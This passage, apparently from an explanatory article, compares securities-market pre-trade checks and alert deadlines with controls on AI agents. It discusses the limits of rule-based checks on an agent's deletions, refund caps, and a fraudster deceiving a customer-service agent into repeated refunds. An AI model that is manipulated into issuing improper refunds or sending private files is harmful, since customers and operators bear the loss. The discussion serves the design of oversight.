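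The European time limit is also stricter than OpenAI's target of 30 minutes for its own agents, because it is shorter and because the five seconds start when the event happens rather than when a system flags it. A European firm that takes an hour to recognise disorderly trading has therefore missed its deadline. However, the European limit applies only to the alert. It would not have forced Knight's staff, who noticed the problem at once, to disconnect the router within a set time.

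### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

A stock order consists of a few standard fields, and the broker sets the limits before the order arrives, so checking it is mostly arithmetic. But an AI agent's request to delete a folder may contain no number that distinguishes a useful deletion from a disastrous one, because that depends on what the user asked for and what the folder contains.

Market manipulation poses the same difficulty for trading rules, because an order may be legal or illegal depending on the trader's purpose. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, asked the SEC to clarify that brokers would not be liable for violations that depend on a customer's intent. The SEC left the detection of manipulation to later surveillance, which can examine many trades together, rather than requiring brokers to detect it before each order.

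Exchanges can also reverse some harm by cancelling trades that were clearly mistakes, whereas an agent's actions often can't be undone. In 2008, for example, exchanges cancelled trades after erroneous orders briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%.

Running totals can still limit some of the damage an agent does. The operator of a customer-service agent could cap refunds at $100 each and $2,000 a day, and checking those limits would cause almost no delay. A fraudster who deceived the agent could still get 20 refunds of $100 in a day, but no more. A cap on the number of emails would do little to protect a customer's medical file, because a single email could send it to the wrong person.
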